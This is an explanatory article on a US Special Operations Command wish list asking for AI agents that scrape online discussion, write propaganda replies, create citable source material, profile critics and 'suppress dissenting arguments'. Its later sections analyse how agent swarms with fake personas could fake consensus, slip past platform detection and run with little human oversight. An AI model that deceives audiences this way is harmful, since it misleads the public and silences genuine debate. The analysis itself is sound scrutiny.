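# The Pentagon document on using AI propaganda to "suppress dissenting arguments"

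## What are military influence operations, and who runs them in the United States?

On 25 August 2025 the American news site The Intercept reported, in *Pentagon Document*, that US Special Operations Command (SOCOM) wanted AI systems to run propaganda campaigns overseas and "suppress dissenting arguments". The report was based on a SOCOM document listing technology that the command hoped to buy within five to seven years. SOCOM wanted the AI systems for what it then called Military Information Support Operations (MISO).

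### The work and its names

An influence operation is an organised effort to change what a chosen audience believes or does. MISO is the American military's term for influence operations aimed at foreigners. Richards, in *Military Information Support Operations (MISO)*, a set of SOCOM briefing slides from 2022, defines them as planned operations that convey "selected information and indicators" to foreign audiences. They aim to influence people's emotions, motives and reasoning, and in the end the behaviour of foreign governments, organisations, groups and individuals. Richards, who managed SOCOM's equipment programme for this work, describes the strategic aim as creating or strengthening foreign attitudes that favour the United States, and the battlefield aim as confusing and demoralising enemy soldiers until they give up and winning over the civilians around them.

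In practice, the work resembles advertising. Under the Joint Chiefs of Staff's November 2014 doctrine manual, *Military Information Support Operations* (MISO), staff start with a behaviour that a commander wants to see, such as local people phoning a hotline to report crime. They study the audience, which can be hostile, neutral or friendly, and design a "series" for it. For the hotline, this could include "wanted" posters, cards with the phone number, radio spots and direct appeals to community leaders. The series goes up the chain for approval, and after its release the staff try to measure whether people acted differently. An air strike may frighten people, but it counts as MISO only if its main purpose was to influence them.

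In one small case from the manual, a five-person Army team and three Marines developed five radio messages in Guatemala in 2012, during a campaign against drug smuggling. They used the messages to tell listeners near the coast that the American and Guatemalan governments were working together against the traffickers. The Joint Chiefs credit the broadcasts with a shift in smuggling patterns within weeks, but give no way to separate the effect of the broadcasts from that of the patrols that were seizing boats and cocaine at the same time. This kind of problem is found throughout the field.

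MISO is propaganda if the word means messages chosen to win an audience's support for the sender's goals, but if the word implies lying, it fits only part of the work. The Congressional Research Service (2020), which advises the US Congress, points out that disinformation is only one tool of information warfare and that true facts can serve the same goals. The military avoids calling its own messages propaganda. The Joint Chiefs dropped their definition of the word from the 2014 manual, though they still used it there to describe rumours that American troops had come to invade Guatemala. MISO differs from military public affairs, the press-office work of giving factual information to audiences at home and abroad.

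MISO was called psychological operations, or PSYOP, until 2010. The military dropped the old name because it sounded threatening, according to Federal News Network's *Army Nixes Psy-Ops* (2010), and a SOCOM spokesman said the new one was more accurate. The new name also caused confusion. By 2017, Army units were calling themselves PSYOP again, while MISO remained the term for what they did, according to Army Times' *The Army's psychological operations community is getting its name back* (2017).

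Secretary Pete Hegseth officially restored the old name, "psychological operations", on 2 December 2025, with immediate effect, in the Department of War's *Changing the Term Military Information Support Operations Back to Psychological Operations* (2025). He kept the definition almost word for word, declared the two terms interchangeable, and allowed officials to keep using "MISO" when they quote statutes. His stated reasons were branding, clarity and a wish to "revive the warrior ethos". He wanted the change complete by 30 September 2026, the end of the fiscal year, and ordered a revision of the Pentagon's governing instruction on the subject. That instruction, the Department of Defense's *Military Information Support Operations (MISO)* (2016), is a controlled document that the public cannot read.

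The change from "MISO" to "Psychological Operations" is visible in SOCOM's slides. A May 2025 briefing, SOCOM (2025), still listed a "MISO Print" system. Its 2026 counterpart, Roman's *Enterprise Information Systems (EIS)*, lists "Psychological Operations Print", though "MISO-Print" remains on one chart. The wish list uses the older term because it came out before Hegseth's order. The letterheads reflect a second renaming. President Trump signed an order in September 2025 to call the Department of Defense the Department of War, as Bloomberg Government's *Trump Switches Back to ‘Department of War’ In Focus on Lethality* (2025) reported, and asked Congress to make the change formal.

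### Who runs them

In the American military, the services, such as the Army and the Navy, recruit, train and equip people, and combatant commands use those people to carry out missions. SOCOM is unusual among combatant commands because it also has its own budget and purchasing organisation, so it can seek out technology directly. Its forces make up about 3% of the military and take less than 2% of the department's budget (Taylor, 2026, *USSOCOM increasingly transforming into its own service, SOF Week reveals*). Its civilian overseer is Assistant Secretary Derrick Anderson, whose office Congress created alongside SOCOM in 1987. Anderson said in May 2026 that the special operations community would "act like a service, not just service-like".

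SOCOM draws its people from across the services. The newest contributor is the Space Force, which now has its own special operations command, as Nieberg (2026) reported in November in *Space Force guardians will now officially serve alongside elite units*.

In influence work, SOCOM mainly leads on doctrine, runs the training and provides the units. The regional combatant commands usually run the campaigns. They cover Africa, the Middle East (Central Command), Europe, North America, Latin America (Southern Command) and the Pacific. The Pacific command was called Indo-Pacific Command from 2018 until June 2026, when it took back its former name, according to Army Times' *Fair winds, INDOPACOM* (2026). Each region also has a special operations headquarters, such as Special Operations Command South. According to the Joint Chiefs of Staff, this headquarters usually controls the Army's active-duty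 influence units in the region. The defense secretary or a senior policy official must approve each programme in advance, and the American ambassador to a country can restrict what the military does there in peacetime.

Most of the specialists are soldiers. The Cipher Brief's *A general's view of future information wars* describes two active-duty groups at Fort Bragg, North Carolina, whose units each focus on a region. The 7th Psychological Operations Battalion, which covers Africa, gained a new company in July 2026, according to DVIDS's *Army Special Operations Activates New Psychological Operations Company at Fort Bragg* (2026). The Army is also merging its psychological operations and information operations specialists into a single branch. The new training course includes AI and has shifted from messaging large populations to influencing an enemy commander's decisions, according to Wasickanin's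 *The U.S. Army's Bold New Approach to Psychological Operations and Cognitive Warfare* (2026).

The department set up the Joint MISO Web Operations Center in 2018 for online influence operations. Teams from the regional commands work there together, using social media, mobile apps and websites to influence foreign audiences. SOCOM pays for the core of the centre and each regional command pays for its own staff, according to the unredacted passages of the *Management Advisory* (2022) by the Department of Defense Inspector General, the department's internal watchdog. In December 2022 the inspector general found that the centre was short of staff. Nine of the seventeen steps meant to bring it to full strength were incomplete, and the department had not yet written the planned handbook for online operations or revised the 2014 manual to cover the internet. Staff told the inspectors that qualified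 people were hard to find and slow to train.

Automation has an obvious appeal for an organisation in that position, and SOCOM has been interested in it since at least 2022. That year, Richards listed artificial intelligence "to maximize automation" among the technologies SOCOM wanted for this work.

The web centre employs contractors alongside soldiers and civil servants, and the Joint Chiefs of Staff say the military often uses commercial firms to produce and distribute material, poll audiences, and supply linguists and writers. Commanders can also hire local writers and radio presenters. Richards names Lockheed Martin as the supplier of hardware for media studios and printing, and smaller firms as suppliers of loudspeakers. Research and development spending was modest, at about $5.4 million in the 2023 fiscal year, and covered portable transmitters, loudspeakers and studios. That figure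 excludes the web centre, so it is a poor guide to the cost of online influence.

Firms with something new to offer can respond to SOCOM's broad agency announcement, which is a standing public invitation to propose research and is not itself a purchase. According to Taylor, SOCOM had 832 active submissions under such announcements in May 2026. DefenseScoop's *SOCOM adds new advanced AI capabilities to tech wish list* describes an amendment that added AI and autonomy to the topics SOCOM invites proposals on.

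### Who the message appears to come from

In this field, attribution means whether and how clearly a message discloses who is behind it. The Joint Chiefs of Staff allow the United States to acknowledge a message immediately, acknowledge it later, or not acknowledge it at all. Every programme must include an attribution plan that specifies the named source, the timing, and whether planners may leave messages unsigned. An ally can also be the named source if it has agreed.

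The most open messages, such as a leaflet signed by American forces or a post from an official account, carry their sender's name. The audience knows whose interests they serve and can discount them, so planners look for something less obvious.

Some websites are less open about their military sponsor. They resemble ordinary news outlets and mention the sponsor only in small print, perhaps on an "About" page. The operator can fairly say that the site discloses its backing, but a reader who reaches one article through a social media link will probably never see the notice. SOCOM makes an even less direct disclosure on its public page *Core Activities*, which acknowledges that it conducts internet-based MISO with Southern Command to counter adversaries' disinformation. The page names no site or account, so someone in Bogotá who has read it still cannot tell which sites or accounts are part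 of the effort.

The far end is the persona, an invented online identity presented as a real person. It may have a name, a photograph, a home town and months of harmless posts about football before the first political one. It relies on people's trust in someone like themselves, and it works only while nobody finds out it is fake. The Pentagon has used fake accounts before, most notoriously to discredit Chinese-made Covid vaccines in the Philippines. DefenseScoop's *Hegseth issues directive to bring back ‘psyop’ terminology* (2025) mentions that operation.

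Hiding the sender of a message is older than the internet and does not require a false identity. In Afghanistan, American units broadcast into the Taliban's radio networks. The Joint Chiefs of Staff recount a police report that six fighters surrendered after hearing messages "from an unknown origin" that told them to stop fighting. A message can be true or false whether or not it names its real source.

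### The AI terms

A large language model (LLM) is an AI system trained on an enormous amount of text to predict which words come next. Developers then train it further to answer questions and follow instructions. Someone with a broken boiler can ask ChatGPT for a polite letter to the landlord, get a draft in seconds, and then ask for a firmer version or one in Spanish. This flexibility also interests propagandists. The Intercept notes that such tools can write on nearly any subject in nearly any tone, from casual trolling to imitation scholarship. Used this way, an LLM only produces text, and a person still has to decide what to ask for and where to post the result.

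An agent, an AI system that takes a series of actions towards a goal with little instruction between steps, takes over some of those decisions. It typically combines an LLM with ordinary software that provides tools such as a web browser or an email account. The model selects an action, the software carries it out and returns the result, and the cycle repeats until the model marks the job as done. The military already builds agents for office chores. In July 2026, a Pentagon photograph showed a Navy officer asking for help with an agent that would create "WAR", which alarmed some people online until a spokesman explained that the letters stood for Weekly Action Report. Vesti.bg's *Гаф или реална заплаха*, a Bulgarian account of the episode, reports that a visiting team had built more than 20 such agents for sailors.

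A multi-agent system consists of several agents with different roles that pass work to one another. To plan a family holiday, one agent might search for flights and another for hotels, while a third adds up the cost and sends the other two back to search again if the total is too high. The agents can run on different LLMs or on one LLM with different instructions. SOCOM asked for multi-agent systems "with specialized roles", which closely matches how its human influence teams already divide the work among people who study the audience, people who write and people who approve. An agent is distinct from a persona, which is the identity the audience sees, and one agent could operate a hundred personas.

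## What does the document ask for?

SOCOM's request for agents with specialised roles appears in a section of its wish list headed "Advanced Technology Augmentations to Military Information Support Operations". SOCOM wants the agents to "increase the scale of influence operations" because, it says, online discussion moves too fast for service members to keep up with. It says a purpose-built program could let it "control narratives and influence audiences in real time". The Intercept published extracts from the passage with its own commentary in between. The phrase "autonomous propaganda outfit", for instance, comes from that commentary, not from SOCOM.

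### The requests one by one

SOCOM leaves the design of the agents open. It would accept either agentic AI or a system of several LLM agents, and the extracts don't name a country, language or social media platform. Agents need little instruction between steps, but SOCOM doesn't ask in the extracts to take people out of the process. Some of its wording, such as "in real time", does suggest doing so, because a person who has to read and approve every reply will struggle to answer strangers that quickly.

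SOCOM wants software whose everyday work would be to "scrape the information environment", interpret what it finds and reply with messages that serve the command's aims. Scraping means automatically copying material from many web pages, and "information environment" is military language for roughly everything people read, hear and share. If a rumour spread in a port city that a visiting American warship had dumped fuel in the harbour, for example, the system would collect the posts, work out who was spreading the story and how people were reacting, and write replies. The Intercept colourfully but accurately describes this as bots scouring internet chatter.

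SOCOM also wants the system to produce "source material that can be referenced to support friendly arguments". In the harbour case, the system could write an article about water quality, put it online and link to it in its replies. If the Navy signs the article and the figures are right, this is close to ordinary press-office work. If the article appears on a site that looks like a local newspaper, readers will think an independent source supports the reply, when the same program produced both. SOCOM's wording allows either case. The military would still require its usual attribution plan, but that plan can allow unsigned messages.

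SOCOM also wants a program that can "access profiles, networks, and systems of individuals or groups" who try to "counter or discredit our messages", and use what it learns to write "a more targeted message" for them. In the port city, the critic might be a fisherman with a photograph of an oil slick, a rival government's press officer, or a journalist who has noticed that all the reassuring accounts opened in the same week. The Intercept takes the request as a sign that the Pentagon is watching people who might expose its propaganda. The wording covers those people and anyone else who disputes the messages.

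SOCOM also wants to rehearse campaigns on simulated people. It wants agents that copy the knowledge, skills, personality and cultural background of each member of a team. It wants to "brainstorm and test operational campaigns against agent-based replicas of individuals and groups", and eventually to have "comprehensive models of entire societies" on which planners can try out scenarios. A planner with ten drafts about the harbour could test them all on a simulated town and send out the one that calmed the simulated residents most. The extracts don't make clear whether a replica of an individual would be a type, such as a middle-aged dock worker, or a copy of a real, named person. Copying a real person would require a great deal of personal data.

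There is less evidence from 2025 about deepfakes, AI-made recordings that pass for real ones. The Intercept reports that the list still includes a need for "offensive deepfake capabilities" but quotes no new wording from SOCOM on the subject.

SOCOM names only "foreign target audiences", but The Intercept points out that posts cross borders easily, so it is hard to guarantee that only foreign audiences will see them.

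### Rebut, drown out or silence?

SOCOM wanted technology that could answer posts, "suppress dissenting arguments" and create material to cite. The Intercept took its headline from the second item. A system could suppress an argument in a weak sense by rebutting it, which leaves the argument in place. It could also post so much other material that few people find the argument, or silence the person who makes it, for example by filing hundreds of false complaints until the platform closes the account.

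The surrounding words are evidence against reading "suppress" as silencing. SOCOM put the phrase between two tasks that both consist of publishing text, and it wants to suppress arguments, not people or accounts. But the verb is hard to reconcile with mere rebuttal. Suppressing an argument normally means making sure that fewer people hear it, and SOCOM uses a milder word, "counter", for what critics do to its messages. The most natural reading is therefore that SOCOM wants to drown out dissenting arguments, which fits both the verb and a machine that mainly produces text. The New York Times warned that posts from GoLaxy, a Chinese system, could drown out genuine debate, and The Intercept considers SOCOM's requests a close match for what GoLaxy reportedly does.

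This is still only the likeliest reading. The extracts contain no ban on false complaints or harassment, and no request for them either.

"Dissenting" matters as much as "suppress" and is less ambiguous. It covers any argument that disagrees with SOCOM's message, even if the argument is true and no foreign government is behind it. That makes it broader than "disinformation", which SOCOM could have written if that was all it wanted to fight. During the Pentagon's campaign against Chinese-made Covid vaccines, a doctor in Manila who defended the Sinovac shot online would have been dissenting from the American message. The doctor would also have been right, since the World Health Organization described the shot as safe and effective.

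### Reading profiles or breaking into accounts?

"Access" is harder to define. It could mean only reading what critics have already made public, such as their profiles, their old posts and the people they follow. It could also mean breaking into accounts or computers. A middle option, which needs no hacking, is using a persona to ask to join a critic's closed group and then reading what the members write there.

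SOCOM's stated purpose supports the mild reading. It wants the information to write a more targeted message, and public posts are often enough for that. SOCOM also lists hacking tools separately. The Intercept's *U.S. SOCOM Procurement Document Announcing Desire to Utilize Deepfakes* (2023) reproduces an earlier edition of the wish list, which has its own heading for offensive cyber tools, including software to track and exploit phones and to disrupt or destroy computer systems. SOCOM's public page of technology interests also lists computer network operations separately from MISO.

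The first evidence for the strong reading is the word "systems". Profiles are often public, and "networks" may just mean who knows whom, but people do not usually publish their systems, and it is hard to see how a program would get into one by reading. SOCOM has also put intrusive requests under the influence heading before. In the 2023 edition, it asked there for a way to "takeover" internet-connected devices, which include home cameras and smart speakers, so that it could collect data from local people and learn which messages they would accept. The same list described another collection tool as working through "public and open source information streams". SOCOM evidently knew how to limit a request to public material, but the 2025 sentence, as quoted, has no such limit.

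The passage is too loosely written to put much weight on single words. In the sentence about the speed of the internet, SOCOM refers to "military remembers", apparently a slip for "members", and "systems" may not have been chosen carefully either. SOCOM clearly wants to gather information about particular critics, down to single individuals, and use it to influence them. The wording is broad enough to include hacking but does not plainly ask for it, and a list of technology interests could not give anyone permission to break into an account in any case.

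### Which document this is

The Intercept called its source a SOCOM document without giving a reference number. The document is almost certainly a version of USSOCOM-BAAST-2020, the broad agency announcement in which SOCOM's science and technology directorate invites research proposals. This is an inference from details that match well.

The Intercept traces the material to SOCOM's acquisition, technology and logistics centre, and the directorate is part of that centre. The five-to-seven-year horizon also appears in the announcement, including in the copy of USSOCOM's *BAA for Advancement of Technologies for Use by Special Operations Forces* on a University of Alaska website. The Intercept writes that the wish list "continues" to include the deepfake request it first reported in 2023. That earlier story was about Amendment 3 of the same announcement.

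The dates also fit. SOCOM posted Amendment 7 on 28 July 2025, four weeks before The Intercept's story, according to the notice history in USSOCOM's *BAA for Advancement of Technologies for Use by Special Operations Forces* (2025). The amendment took effect on 1 August, and SOCOM warned readers of "extensive changes". DefenseScoop found a new subsection of the amended announcement in which SOCOM sought agentic AI, though for drones and other unmanned vehicles.

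If this identification is right, reposts that call the document classified or leaked are wrong. SOCOM posts the announcement and its amendments on SAM.gov, the US government's public website for contract opportunities. Amendment 3 is marked "UNCLASSIFIED", and the Modern War Institute at West Point described that version as "publicly available". The Intercept says only that it reviewed the document.

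The public can read what SOCOM wants, but companies can send classified submissions to a separate address, so their proposals may not be public.

### From wish list to contract

A company first submits a quad chart, a four-part summary of its idea, team, cost and schedule. *Science & Technology Deep Dive* (Strahan, 2025), a set of slides by the then deputy director of SOCOM's science and technology office, describes the next steps. Staff decide whether the idea is "disruptive" or "incremental". They send disruptive ideas to SOCOM's component commands, whose troops would use the result, and incremental ones to the offices that buy and upgrade existing equipment. In the 2023 edition, SOCOM listed its influence requests under disruptive technologies.

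If reviewers like the quad chart, SOCOM asks for a white paper of up to five pages. Each round of review takes about 30 days. SOCOM then invites the companies with the best white papers to submit a full proposal, and only after that can it make an award. SOCOM warned in the 2023 edition that higher priorities within the command could rule out awards.

In Amendment 3, SOCOM asked for projects that would cost $3 million to $15 million in total and take 24 to 60 months. It wanted them to fall between levels 2 and 6 on the technology readiness scale, which the military uses to describe how close an invention is to working. At level 2, someone has thought of a practical use for a basic principle but may have no proof that it will work. At level 6, developers test a prototype in conditions similar to those it would face in use. SOCOM has since revised the sections on submission and review, so these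 figures may have changed.

SOCOM had little money for this research. In May 2025, Strahan said the area that included MISO had a budget of about $12 million a year, which also covered directed energy, electronic warfare, offensive cyber tools and conventional weapons effects. A $15 million influence project spread over five years would have used $3 million a year, a quarter of that budget. Strahan's later slides in *Science & Technology Overview* give the area $14 million for the 2026 fiscal year and no longer list MISO among its subjects. SOCOM may have moved the work elsewhere, or Strahan may have shortened the list, which still includes "non-kinetic attack", a term that could cover influence operations.

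The announcement is still worth taking seriously, because a successful project can go further than a prototype. The legal authorities cited in USSOCOM's *BAA for Advancement of Technologies for Use by Special Operations Forces* (2023) cover follow-on production as well as research and prototypes. In the 2023 edition, SOCOM also told companies that the chance of their work becoming a real programme or military capability was "of paramount importance" in judging their technical approach.

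Strahan's slides also show that SOCOM updates the announcement by asking its component commands and purchasing offices what they need, in time for the following year's selections. The influence passage therefore probably came from people who run influence operations or buy equipment for them. It is better evidence of what those people want than of what the Pentagon's leadership has decided.

### How the list grew

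SOCOM was interested in using AI for influence before ChatGPT was released. The Intercept recounts that in 2019 a senior Pentagon official responsible for special operations called for an end to the military's "20th century approach to messaging". The official wanted to amplify private citizens and non-governmental organisations that expose rivals' misdeeds. The following year General Richard Clarke, then SOCOM's commander, said that information operations would need AI and machine learning tools to understand "how the adversary is thinking, how the population is thinking".

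The Intercept treats these remarks as a sign that SOCOM wants to influence entire populations, not only enemy soldiers. Clarke's reference to "the population" supports that reading. But Clarke mostly described using the tools to understand people, which is very different from using software to argue with them.

The Daily Caller News Foundation, relying on The Intercept, reported that SOCOM added the influence section to the announcement in October 2022. The notice history fits this account. SOCOM issued Amendment 2 that month. When it issued Amendment 3 in February 2023, it reported changes only to the closing date and the submission instructions, so the influence requests in that amendment must be older. The Intercept's *U.S. Special Forces Want to Use Deepfakes for Psy-Ops* (2023) brought them to public attention in March 2023.

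SOCOM was blunter in that edition than in any of the 2025 extracts. It asked for technology for "influence operations, digital deception, communication disruption, and disinformation campaigns". Listed alongside "digital deception", the last item looks like something SOCOM wanted to be able to do, though a charitable reading is that it wanted to defeat such campaigns. SOCOM also asked for ways to gather material from social and local media, take over connected devices, and use "deep fake" or similar technology to generate messages and deliver them through "non-traditional channels", a term it did not explain. All three requests were for use in "peer/near peer" environments, meaning confrontations with powers roughly as strong as the United States.

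A different request drew attention in October 2024, when The Intercept (2024) reported on a 76-page wish list from Joint Special Operations Command, the part of SOCOM that handles its most secretive missions. The command wanted technology to "generate convincing online personas" for social media, and The Intercept reported that neither people nor computers were supposed to be able to detect the fakes. The stated purpose was to "gather information from public online forums", as quoted in RNA News' *The Pentagon Wants to Use AI to Create Deepfake Internet Users*, a repost of the same article. That is intelligence work, not propaganda, but the two can overlap because a fake user who can read a forum without arousing suspicion can also post in it.

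The 2025 passage describes much more automation than the 2022 requests. In 2022, SOCOM wanted tools that would collect data and generate content, but it still expected its MISO staff to "craft and direct" the messages. By 2025, it wanted a system that would collect and analyze data, write messages and replies, and help plan the campaign.

Amendment 7 is the best guess for when SOCOM made this change, because DefenseScoop found that the subsection on agentic AI was new. SOCOM may have made it earlier, since it reported "numerous revisions" to its technology interests in November 2023 and updated them again in Amendment 6, which took effect on 30 November 2024 (USSOCOM, 2024). Amendment 6 also extended the announcement to the end of 2030, although an older sentence in the public notice still gives the closing date as 31 December 2025.

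SOCOM is interested in other technologies for influence work besides AI. Its page of technology interests lists AI to support information operations, including MISO, along with mass text messaging, disposable loudspeakers, sound projection and "overt and covert holographic imaging" from the ground, the air or space. Some of these ideas may never be developed, and the fact that SOCOM lists a technology is weak evidence that it exists or soon will.

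### SOCOM's reply and what followed

SOCOM did not deny the report. Its spokesman Dan Lessard told The Intercept that the command was pursuing "cutting-edge, AI-enabled capabilities". He said that SOCOM develops and uses all of them under the Defense Department's Responsible AI framework, and that the framework ensures accountability and transparency "by requiring human oversight and decision-making". He also said that SOCOM's internet-based influence work (MISO) complies with American law and policy, does not target the American public, and supports national security objectives.

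The promise of human decision-making is the most relevant part, but it is vague. It could mean that a person approves each message before it goes out, or approves a campaign once and lets the agents carry it out. Only the second fits easily with influencing audiences "in real time". In the remarks The Intercept printed, Lessard did not explain what SOCOM meant by "suppress" or "access".

SOCOM took its next public step on agents less than four months later, on 12 December 2025, when it called for companies, universities, laboratories and individuals to demonstrate agentic AI to special operations forces, as MeriTalk reported. It scheduled the trials for 13 to 17 April 2026 at Avon Park Air Force Range in Florida. DefenseScoop's *SOCOM seeks candidates for agentic AI experimentation* quotes the command as wanting agents that make decisions and carry out complex tasks "without human intervention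 or with limited human intervention". SOCOM ruled out software that only follows pre-programmed rules. It also wanted agents that would fit into its existing software and run on small computers with little power.

SOCOM listed software development, cybersecurity, business intelligence, decision support, intelligence gathering and analysis, and mission planning and control as uses for these agents, but not influence work. Agents that can plan missions may also help plan propaganda, but the call is poor evidence that SOCOM was building the system in the wish list. A place at the trials was also not a sale, since USSOCOM (2025) stated that submissions were not proposals for contracts.

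In a part of the call outside the influence extracts, SOCOM cautioned that in some cases, such as firing weapons, agents must not keep learning while in use, because this "may lead to undesired behavior". An agent that argues with strangers could also pick up undesired behaviour, but SOCOM did not mention that case.

It is unclear whether SOCOM has paid anyone to build the influence system. The notice history ends on 28 July 2025 with Amendment 7 and contains only amendments, corrections and changes of contact. Strahan's later slides describe the announcement as still posted and periodically updated. They also list other ways to sell to SOCOM, including a standing invitation for commercial products and a small-business programme that pays $175,000 for a first study and $1.3 million for a prototype. A company could therefore be working on some version of these requests under a contract with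 no visible link to the wish list.

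## How would such a system work, and where would it fail?

SOCOM left the design open, but its requests amount to a loop in which software collects posts, judges the situation, drafts a reply, checks it, publishes it, measures the reaction and starts again. The extracts mention collecting, analysing and responding. The checking step is inferred from the command's promise of human oversight, and the measuring step from ordinary MISO practice.

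### The loop, stage by stage

The software can collect posts only from places it can access, and a better language model does not provide that access. Platforms limit automated copying, and private chats are mostly out of reach. In some countries, much of the conversation does not happen online. Schroeder, Lutscher and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Disinformation and Malicious AI Swarms*, cite an estimate that 36% of people in Africa used the internet in 2025, and a survey of 38 African countries in which radio was still the most widely used source of news. They warn that anyone who uses social media to gauge public opinion can mistake agreement among internet users, which may be fake, for national opinion.

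Current models do much of the judging well. In the harbour example, a model could translate thousands of posts, group those that repeat the fuel rumour and separate angry posts from jokes. RAND's *Acquiring Generative Artificial Intelligence for U.S. Department of Defense Influence Activities* (2025) concludes that generative AI could "dramatically improve" the analysis, planning and assessment of this work, but calls it a tool, "not the answer". Judging whether to reply at all is harder, because a reply can spread a rumour that would have faded by evening. Models also perform worse in languages with little training text. Schroeder, Lutscher and colleagues report large gaps between English and African languages in classification, reasoning, knowledge and writing.

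Models are strongest at drafting. In experiments described in the same paper, small models on ordinary computers quickly and cheaply produced short political messages in the voice of an invented person. Nobody has tested such models in a coordinated real-world campaign, and the experiments do not show what a whole campaign would cost.

A long conversation is harder than a single message because the persona has to stay consistent. An account posing as a dock worker's widow can't later say that her husband was just promoted. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes how Generative Agents, an early research system, handled this problem in a simulated town of 25 inhabitants. The software recorded everything each agent experienced, retrieved the relevant entries before the agent acted, and periodically had the agent draw broader conclusions from them. Without those steps, the agents lost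 coherence within hours of simulated time.

The checking stage has to confirm that a reply is true and follows the approved plan, including its rules on audience and attribution. A second model can compare a draft with a fact sheet, but it can do little about a claim that no fact sheet covers yet, such as what leaked into the harbour an hour ago. If the checker is built on the same model that wrote the draft, it will also tend to miss the same mistakes.

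Publishing takes ordinary software and a supply of accounts. The obstacle is the platforms, which look for groups of accounts that behave too similarly for it to be a coincidence. In *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy*, Schroeder, Cha and colleagues (2025) expect language models to weaken that defence, because accounts no longer need to post the same text.

Software can count views, likes and replies, and use the counts to choose the next message. Schroeder, Cha and colleagues think agents might one day run millions of small comparisons between versions of a message and spread the winners faster than people could. But engagement is a poor measure of what SOCOM wants. A reply that reassures a worried reader may get no response, while one that starts a quarrel gets hundreds, so a system that learns from the counts could drift towards starting quarrels. The command would still need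 surveys or people on the ground to find out whether anyone's beliefs or behaviour had changed.

### From one agent to many

SOCOM's agents "with specialized roles" could be one agent for each stage of the loop. A more ambitious version would be a swarm. Schroeder, Cha and colleagues define this as a set of AI-controlled agents that have persistent identities and memories, pursue shared goals while varying their tone and content, adapt in real time, need little human oversight and can work across platforms. Older networks of fake accounts mostly repeated the same material on a schedule. In a swarm, one persona might ask about the fuel story, another might answer with a link, and a third, seemingly a stranger to both, might say that the answer settles the matter. In their account, the danger is fabricated consensus, because people adjust their opinions to what others around them seem to think.

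Their paper is partly a forecast. By October 2026, Schroeder, Lutscher and colleagues still saw "no clear evidence" that fully autonomous swarms were running influence operations at scale. They describe a ladder of four levels:

1. People use AI to write, translate or vary messages.
2. People direct a set of AI-written personas.
3. Agents change messages and targets in response to the audience, with less supervision.
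4. Agents also revise the campaign's intermediate goals.

SOCOM's wording fits the third level best. The paper predicts that mixed teams will come before full autonomy, with people supplying local knowledge, judgement and credible accounts while models translate and produce content in volume. The American military already hires contractors and local writers for this work, so it could build such a team without reorganising much.

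### Rehearsing on simulated people

The rehearsals SOCOM wants depend on realistic simulated people. To make one, researchers give a language model a description of a person and instruct it to answer questions as that person would. The description may be a few traits, such as age, sex and education, or many pages of the person's own words. The researchers then ask the real person the same questions and compare the answers.

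The best-known demonstration is *Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People* (Park, Zou and colleagues, 2024). The researchers recruited 1,052 Americans, chosen to reflect the country's mix of ages, races, regions and politics. An AI interviewer spoke to each person for two hours about their life and views, producing transcripts that averaged 6,491 words. The researchers then made an agent for each person by putting the full transcript in a language model's instructions. The people and their agents answered the same questions, including 177 from the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of American attitudes. The people answered everything again two weeks later, because people don't always give the same answers twice.

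The agents chose the same answer as the people they simulated 68.85% of the time, against about 27% for random guessing. The people matched their own earlier answers 81.25% of the time. The study's famous 85% figure is the ratio of the agents' score to the people's, and the agents still missed almost a third of the answers. Agents given only a person's age, gender, race and politics scored 71% on the same scale. SOCOM would rarely have two-hour interviews with the residents of a foreign port, so 71% is the more relevant figure, but only if the model predicts them as well as it predicts Americans.

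Planners need to know how people will react to a message, not just what they think in general. Park and colleagues also ran five social science experiments on both the people and the agents. The agents given interviews reproduced the four effects that appeared among the people and, like the people, showed no significant effect in the fifth. But in a later version of the paper, which uses Claude Opus 5.5, agents given only demographic traits overestimated the effects by a median factor of 8.2, and agents given both interviews and survey answers overestimated them by a median factor of 4.9. The agents ranked the effects in roughly the right order, so they might help planners choose between drafts, but ten versions of a message about a harbour would differ far less than five unrelated experiments. In games about sharing and trust, played for real money, the agents predicted people's choices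 no better than the group average did, which is a bad sign for MISO because it aims to change behaviour.

Evidence on published messages is mixed. *Grounding Language Models in Revealed Audience Behavior* (2026) cites work in which raw model output recovered only 39% of the effect in experiments by Upworthy, a website that tested alternative headlines on its readers. It also cites a study in which simulated readers overstated the effect of rewriting a headline. If the error can be in either direction, a planner can't correct for it with a rule of thumb.

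Simulations also struggle with polling, which is an easier task. For Pew Research Center's *Can AI Stand In for Human Survey-Takers?* (2026), researchers used Claude Opus 4.6 and extended personal profiles to build a "digital twin" of each respondent in three American surveys. Across nearly 300 questions, the twins' results differed from the real ones by an average of 12 percentage points. The twins also made common views look nearly universal. For example, 95% of the twins of Republicans and people who lean Republican viewed Israel favourably, compared with 58% of the real respondents. The twins were also slow to reflect changes in opinion. According to Pew Research Center's *Synthetic surveys and ‘timely and topical’ questions* (2026), real approval of President Trump fell from 37% in January to 34% in April, while the twins gave 46% both times. Influence campaigns often respond to recent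 events, when a simulated public is most likely to be out of date.

A simulated population can match the real totals and still be made up of unrealistic people. Kumagae and Kaneko (2026), in *Silicon Samples Match the Answers but Not the Respondents*, treated each person's answers to 100 questions as a single point and measured how far each real person was from the nearest simulated one. They divided the 95th percentile of those distances by the same figure for real people compared with one another. A score of 1 would mean that the simulated group resembled the real one as closely as another sample of people would. Six models scored between 1.20 and 1.28 on a survey of values, and between 1.28 and 1.37 on an election survey. A crude program that drew each answer separately, in the real proportions, did better, at 1.16 and 1.25. It had the advantage of being given those proportions, but it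 did not account for which opinions go together. A planner who tests a message on simulated devout dock workers who distrust the government may therefore be testing it on people unlike any in the town.

Those tests used Americans, who feature heavily in models' training data. *Silicon sampling answers with country-level assumptions, not individual attitudes* (Wang, 2026) compared simulated answers with a survey of 30 European countries. When the description left out the country, the simulated differences between countries were almost uncorrelated with the real ones (median correlation −0.03). Adding the country's name raised the correlation to 0.52, but adding more personal detail brought no consistent gain. In effect, the models applied one assumption per country to everybody there. Averaging the real survey results of neighbouring countries, without AI, gave more accurate estimates. Wang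 tested two small models, and larger ones may do better.

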